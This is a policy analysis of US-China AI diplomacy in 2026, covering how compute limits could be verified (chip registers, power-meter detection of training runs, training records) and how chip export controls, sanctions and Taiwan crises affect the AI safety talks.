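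**A chip register** records who owns each chip and where it is. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because developers are learning to train one model across several sites. No official register covers the world, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. If those million chips were as powerful as H100s, they could handle five of the runs in the example at once. However, they may belong to many small firms that aren't hiding them.

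Inspectors could start with simple tools. Scher and Thiergart propose that they count chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow line to the rest of the building. The slow line could carry answers to users, but not the huge volume of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code, so this is one of the less intrusive ways to rule out a large training run.

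**Devices in the chips** could reveal the most about what the chips are doing. A chip could be designed to start only with approved software, keep a log of its work and return a yes or no to a verifier's queries. Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia and Huawei have both introduced or announced some of the necessary features, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot test with Anthropic. The researchers expect the current versions to be hackable.

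Each government would also have to trust chips that the other country's companies designed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. Governments might find it easier to accept a separate device, placed beside the chips, that experts from both countries had examined. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records the data passing in and out of a cluster for later checking, but the design is still schematic.

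**Training records** allow a verifier to check a run after it has finished. Yonadav Shavit proposed the basic method in 2023 in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* The developer saves copies of the model as it trains, along with the data and code, and the verifier repeats selected stretches to see whether they lead from one copy to the next. The verifier doesn't need to repeat the whole run. If a developer falsified 5 percent of the stretches, and repeating a false one always exposed it, then 60 randomly chosen stretches would catch the fraud with a probability of

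1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Finding a place to do this is hard because the records contain everything a competitor would want to steal, and the verifier needs powerful chips to repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart call for a data center that both governments consider secure, and they admit that this would be difficult to achieve. A developer could also keep a whole run out of the records, and sampling them would never reveal it.

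**Employees** may know about violations that no sensor can detect. Wasil and colleagues point to the American program that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In 2016 three whistleblowers exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million to settle the case. But they were reporting a company to their own government, while an engineer who reported a secret state project to a foreign government could go to prison for espionage. Regular interviews would give staff a safer way to speak if officials stayed out of the room. Even so, a large secret project can keep its staff quiet for years, as the Soviet germ weapons program did.

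### Catching a training run by its rhythm

The most encouraging recent research is on power use. Data centers use much of their computing for inference (running finished models for users), and a developer could train a new model while claiming to do inference. During training, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Power draw during inference has no steady rhythm because the mix of users' requests keeps changing.

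In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their method distinguished training from the other kinds of work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. But the method relied on ten million readings a second from a probe beside the chip, and no government is likely to allow foreign probes on all its chips.

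A single meter on a building's power supply would be far less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and found that two readings a second are enough to detect training. When the operator did not try to hide training, their method detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. They also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm of training. Only one defeated the method over five minutes. Varying the amount of work in each step enormously hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs.

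In small training experiments, hiding from the meter also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to get an equally good model. If that held for the example, the run would need between 355,000 and 674,000 chips instead of 184,000, which would make the site much easier for satellites to see.

These results come from a mathematical model of a data center, and nobody has repeated them at a real one. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Even at the stricter setting they used for full days, which has a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a verifier watching 100 honest sites would get a false alarm about every ten days. The governments would need a quiet way to resolve these alarms, or they would cause new disputes.

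*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) said in April that nobody had systematically tested how well such methods withstand deliberate evasion. That work has since begun, and Kimpson and colleagues cite a test based on the chips' own readings in which accuracy fell from 98 percent to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest disguised workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), from November, cites recordings of a subtler trick, in which operators hide episodes of training inside declared inference.

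### The same model on 13 megawatts

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. If better methods cut the required computing twentyfold, the run in the example would need about 9,200 chips and 13 MW. That is close to the size at which satellites start to miss sites. If the developer also spread the run over 180 days instead of 90, it would need 4,600 chips and 6.4 MW.

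*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months per halving, a twentyfold cut takes just under three years; across the full range, it takes from under two years to about five. The estimate covers models up to 2023, and progress may have sped up or slowed down since.

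Distributed training would make small sites more useful to a government that wanted to cheat. Three buildings of about 4 MW each could share the 13 MW run, and Clymer's classifier would probably miss all of them. Training across distant sites is slower because the chips have to exchange results over longer connections with less bandwidth, but the government might accept the delay to keep the run secret. The original 257 MW run would need about 26 sites of 10 MW, which would be harder to arrange without a leak.

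A developer could also rent chips in a third country. Its own government's list of data centers would leave these out, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind the host. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance*, cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected, for business reasons. If the host cooperates, a rented run might be easier to find than one in a developer's own building. The two governments should therefore require developers to declare the computing they use anywhere in the world, as well as the sites they own.

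Any limit on training also needs a definition of which work counts. After a model's main training, developers now use large amounts of computing to improve it through practice on difficult tasks. The model spends much of this time writing answers, so its power use may look more like inference. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, which involves no training. A limit low enough to catch the later training would be harder to check, because a small number of chips could exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten list a draft treaty that would forbid more than 10²³ operations of such training. By the formula above, about 37 chips could do that much in 90 days, and they would fit in a shipping container.

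The draft treaties differ on the main limit, with proposed bans starting at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. A violator would need about 367,000 chips for 90 days to reach the highest limit, but only 370 to reach the lowest. No known method could reliably find 370 chips, so a negotiator who asks for the strictest limit may get a promise that nobody can check.

Open-weight models also make a limit on training less effective. The best Chinese models, many of them open-weight, are only months behind the American frontier, and copying a published model doesn't require a large data center. A limit on training could delay new dangerous abilities, but it wouldn't remove those that published models already have.

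How long AI remains easier to check than biology therefore depends on the promise. Checks on the largest runs should stay feasible as long as leading developers need hundreds of thousands of chips, and the growth of their data centers suggests they will for some years. A ban on reaching a particular ability might be enforceable for only about three years before the computing it takes becomes too small to find. How people use a model they have downloaded is already about as hard to check as biology. Baker and colleagues sensibly recommend using verification to understand the newest abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread.

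### Whether China would accept transparency from behind

China would open its data centers from a weak position. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts the computing capacity of China's Horinger data center at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in the United States. From a full register, the American officials who decide which chips China may buy would learn how many chips Huawei can make and how many smuggled Nvidia chips Chinese companies have.

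The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air. Moscow refused and called the idea spying. It had fewer bombers than Americans feared, and secrecy hid this. In 1987, when the two arsenals were roughly equal, it accepted American inspectors at its missile sites. This suggests that a government that is behind will resist transparency until it catches up. But the Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce military spending. If his politics explain the change better than the balance of weapons does, China might accept inspections while still behind, or refuse them after catching up.

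China also has less to hide than the Soviet Union did, because outsiders already publish estimates of its largest sites. Beijing would benefit too, since its officials would like to know what American companies are doing with ten times the computing power. Washington may be just as reluctant, since it refused laboratory visits in 2001 and the present administration seems very unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors to a data center in Memphis.

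A first promise should therefore not require inspections. Each government could declare every AI data center on its territory that uses more than 100 MW and update the list twice a year. The other could check most of the list by satellite. Because the list would be based on electric power, Beijing also wouldn't have to declare how many chips it has or how good they are. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, which was far more sensitive.

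The two governments could also test power meters together at a commercial data center in a third country. One team would try to hide a training run, and the other would try to find it. The governments would learn whether the method works outside a simulation without having to open sites of their own.

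## Handling chips, sanctions and crises alongside the talks

A joint test of AI computing would use the kind of chips that Washington tries hardest to keep from China. The two governments could keep AI safety talks separate from their disputes over chips, tariffs and Taiwan. Or they could offer something on one subject to gain something on another, which diplomats call linkage.

### Separate talks or a single bargain

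Talks about dangers that would hurt both countries are worth keeping separate from disputes over chips and sanctions. A warning about a runaway AI agent is useful even during a tariff fight, and engineers can compare tests without waiting for a trade deal. To keep the subjects apart, the governments need a narrow agenda and another place to raise their complaints. They also need restraint, because either side can stall the talks by raising chips at every session, as China did in Geneva.

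Safety talks kept separate from disputes over chips and sanctions can produce only what each government would give up for safety alone, which so far looks like very little. Linking the issues can produce more. In October 2025, when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, Trump halved a tariff he had imposed over the drug fentanyl, and Xi promised to stop shipments of chemicals used to make it. Washington also suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. In return, Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets for motors and weapons.

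Either side could take back its Busan concessions if the other cheated. But the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, anything the governments have linked to it may collapse too.

Negotiators could also leave chips to the economic talks, and the two governments seem to be doing roughly that. The alert system Bessent proposed in September did not cover chip controls. In October, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, listed likely topics for the November session. The list included grading risks and reporting incidents, but not chips.

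This gives China somewhere to complain, and Busan showed that economic negotiators can trade away an export rule. But the subjects are only formally separate. He Lifeng and Bessent lead on both, and China's commerce ministry counts the September conversation as part of the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A breakdown over trade could easily stop the AI talks too.

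### Chips for safety

Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips, and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer wants Washington to reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He thinks a grand bargain to calm the whole AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable.

The exchange would be lopsided because Washington could not take back delivered chips, while China could drop its safety measures a month later, perhaps without anyone noticing. More chips would help Chinese companies train more capable models, which might add to the danger. Washington could also end up trading chips for tests that Chinese laboratories already run for their own reasons.

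The US may also get less from China in exchange for chips than it used to. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* quotes Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is developing its own. The H200 is the best chip China can buy under license. Chinese companies rent better chips abroad, so they probably still want those, but they are the chips Washington is least willing to sell.

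Rented chips would be easier to bargain with than exported ones, because the owner can cut off access if the customer's government breaks its word. The customer would keep any model it had already trained. The American chip rule of November 2026 gives Washington a way to control this rental business. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800 units, so the threshold is

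12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is 0.4 percent of the 184,000 chips in the earlier frontier training example. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with the same score, which would be nearly three times the threshold.

Washington could offer short-term licenses for more computing power to Chinese companies that run agreed tests and preserve their logs. If a company stopped doing so, its license would lapse. Congress would probably object, and Chinese companies might not want to depend on computers that Washington could switch off. Still, a small trial would risk much less than easing export controls generally.

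### How the controls look from Beijing

In their commentary *AI*, Sun and Zhang (2024), two researchers at Tsinghua University, call it contradictory to hold a dialogue with China while suppressing its technology. They say the controls make China much less willing to cooperate, and that official talks tend to get stuck on restrictions and sanctions.

The controls do not prove bad faith, because a government can fear both an AI accident and a stronger Chinese army. But Chinese officials have to guess at the motive, and some American supporters of AI talks say openly that they want to constrain China. Beijing also restricts exports while it negotiates. It announced the rare earth controls three weeks before the Busan meeting.

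Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. If they met every quarter and paused new measures for a month before each session, the pauses would cover a third of the year, which Washington is unlikely to accept. Agencies might also hold their measures until the day after a session, which could look worse. It would be more realistic for each government to warn the other privately a day or two before a new measure and explain the reasons for it.

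### Whether the pressure of 2015 would work again

Before the 2015 cyber promise, Washington threatened sanctions that it could drop without either government giving up much. Chip controls are harder to end, because Washington wants to keep its lead in AI however carefully China tests its models. If good behavior won't end the controls, China has no reason to make concessions to get them lifted.

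Sanctions over copied models would be closer to the 2015 threat. Some Americans accuse Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. The accusations intensified in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI surprised Silicon Valley by releasing Kimi K3. Xiao reports that Bessent then suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and that Beijing accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

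| | Sanctions threat of 2015 | Chip controls | Sanctions over copied models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What China would have to give up | Commercial hacking, which was losing its value | Nothing that Washington has specified | A cheap way to catch up |
| What Washington would lose by lifting the pressure | Little | Part of its lead in computing power | Little |

Even in the third case, China would be giving up something valuable. Cheating by a company would also be hard to prove, since distillation needs no break-in and a customer can send thousands of questions through accounts under other names. The American developer would have some evidence in its customer records, but Beijing would have to trust a competitor's description of them.

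China can also retaliate more forcefully now. It announced the rare earth controls ten days after Washington extended its export blacklist on 29 September 2025. A new threat over AI could end as that exchange did in Busan, with each side suspending its latest restrictions but neither making a promise about safety.

Pressure on AI also undermines its own purpose. Chip controls encourage China to build its own supply chain, which leaves Washington with less to withhold later. They also give Chinese companies a reason to hide how much computing power they have, which negotiators would need to know before they could limit training. The sanctions threatened in 2015 did not have this problem, because freezing a hacker's bank account does not make intrusions harder to trace.

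### The chip rule before the Shenzhen summit

The two governments had plenty of chances to call off the AI talks in 2026.

| Date | Dispute | Contact that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | China protested against an American move to close "loopholes" in chip controls | The AI conversation in New York on 20 September |
| Summer | Washington and Beijing exchanged accusations over copied models and a flaw in Claude | The New York conversation and the September summit |
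| 16 November | Washington released the rule on rented chips | The Shenzhen summit on 19 November |
| 30 November | Washington warned companies about new Chinese regulations | The presidents planned to meet in Miami on 14–15 December |

The Claude dispute began when China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the American model. Xiao says that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Engineers can confirm whether such a flaw exists, but they can't easily tell whether someone put it there on purpose. A private report to Anthropic, Claude's developer, might have let engineers settle whether the flaw existed before the matter became political.

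The chip rule was a much more serious test. It limits rentals worldwide and requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, so Bessent's own department helped prepare the restriction while he was leading the AI dialogue. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that at a dinner in New York less than a week before the rule came out, Bessent said the two countries should put their common goals above their competing interests.

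The US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the same day the presidents met in Shenzhen. Two days earlier, the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the restrictions departed from the leaders' consensus (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

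Xi nevertheless went to the airport to welcome Trump, and the two sides promised more cooperation on AI. A joint working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23–24 November. UDN reported that preparations also continued for the AI session planned for 27 November, but in early December it was unclear whether the governments had held it.

This shows that a new chip control doesn't have to stop AI talks. Earlier, in October 2023, Washington tightened its chip controls, and four weeks later Biden and Xi still agreed to begin the talks that led to Geneva.

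Still, the governments may not have separated AI safety from chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing sees the new restrictions as the work of a divided administration and wants to stay close to the president to prevent more. If she is right, the chip dispute gave Xi an extra reason to meet. He may have less reason when Trump leaves office, or if Trump cannot restrain a new Congress that wants stricter controls.

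China may also retaliate later. Data centers that already rent chips to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licenses, so the licensing requirement won't fully affect some of them until mid-February 2027. The AI talks have so far required little of either government. Nobody knows whether China would keep attending if it had begun to share test results, or how a crisis over Taiwan would affect the talks.

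### How a visit to Taiwan stopped talks in 2022

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Three days later China canceled three kinds of military meetings and suspended cooperation in five other areas. Five of the eight contacts resumed as follows.

| Contact | Resumed | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | November 2022 | 3 months |
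| Defense policy talks | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Cooperation against illegal drugs | January 2024 | Almost 18 months |
| Meetings on safety at sea and in the air | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Calls between regional commanders | September 2024 | 25 months |

The safety meetings took place under the maritime agreement that Godek and Elmgren recommend as a model for AI. China canceled them while its forces were holding large exercises around Taiwan, when the risk of an accident had risen.

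Other contacts continued. On 26 August, three weeks after the suspensions, the two governments agreed to let American inspectors examine the audits of Chinese companies listed in the United States. Those companies would otherwise have risked being delisted. Biden and Xi met that November.

China probably chose to suspend these contacts because Washington wanted them more than Beijing did, as with the cyber working group in 2014. It may also have chosen the military meetings because the dispute was about Taiwan. The Taiwan dispute does not explain the suspension of the climate and drug talks, but it is consistent with China's decision in July 2024 to suspend nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Under either explanation, an incident channel that Washington proposed would be at risk of suspension, especially if it also carried warnings about military AI.

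The United States has stopped talks too. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing in February 2023 because of the Chinese balloon.

A fixed calendar would help the AI talks resume after a quarrel, because neither government would have to ask for the next meeting and appear to give in. Either government could still skip it, but its absence would be obvious.

The talks also need a working-level lead, an official below Bessent or He who can keep preparing when ministers are busy or angry. In 2022 China cut working-level contacts but kept presidential ones, so this official would need protection from senior leaders. The presidents could state in writing that the incident channel stays open when other talks stop. Presidential meetings also restarted most of the contacts in the table, with climate talks resuming after November 2022 and military and drug talks after November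 2023.

Unofficial dialogues can continue the technical work while official talks are suspended. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue outlasted the suspensions of 2022. Sun and Zhang suggest that such groups meet before official sessions to find out where the two sides differ, and afterwards to review what happened. During a suspension, the groups could at least keep the lists of contacts and technical terms up to date. But unofficial ties can break too, as some between laboratories did after COVID-19.

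### Whether talks mainly serve delay

Skeptics argue that talks let China catch up while Washington hesitates to impose restrictions. If Washington postpones sanctions to protect the next meeting, Beijing has a reason to keep scheduling meetings without conceding anything. The meetings also make China look like a responsible AI power whatever its companies do.

There is some evidence that Washington holds back sanctions and export controls to protect its diplomacy with Beijing. It reportedly dropped sanctions over the Salt Typhoon hacks to protect the trade truce. However, the administration released the November chip rule three days before a summit. Any respectability Beijing gains from talks seems minor, since it has launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

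R Street favors talks but opposes formal limits on AI. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934, and R Street says years of compliance had left the other powers with navies shaped by limits Japan no longer accepted. It also cites the Soviet germ weapons program as an example of secret cheating.

The naval example is weaker than it looks. The treaty limited Japan to three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage and required it to give two years' notice before leaving. The treaty was also not the only reason for a weaker American navy, since Congress did not fund all the smaller warships that the United States was free to build during the 1920s. But two years' notice would help less in AI, where the leading American models are only months ahead of Chinese ones.

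R Street makes a strong case against limits that nobody can check, but that case doesn't justify refusing every agreement. A written duty to report incidents wouldn't restrict what American companies build, and R Street itself supports channels for managing crises. Talks also give Washington information, as the former officials cited by Chow argue.

Better records could show who is right. American officials could list every measure they postponed for the sake of the talks and how long they delayed each one. Before a session, analysts could write down what they expected the Chinese delegation to reveal, then check afterward whether they had learned anything new. If most of the answers were already public, the claim that the talks yield new information would look weak.

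Setting deadlines for easy tasks would be the most direct test of whether China is stalling. Both governments could define an incident, name duty officers and send a test message without giving up any technology. Slow bureaucracies can look like stalling, and the cyber hotline took eleven months to open. But if China had done none of these things by September 2027, a year after agreeing to the channel, and Washington had done its share, the skeptics' view that China was stalling would be the better explanation.
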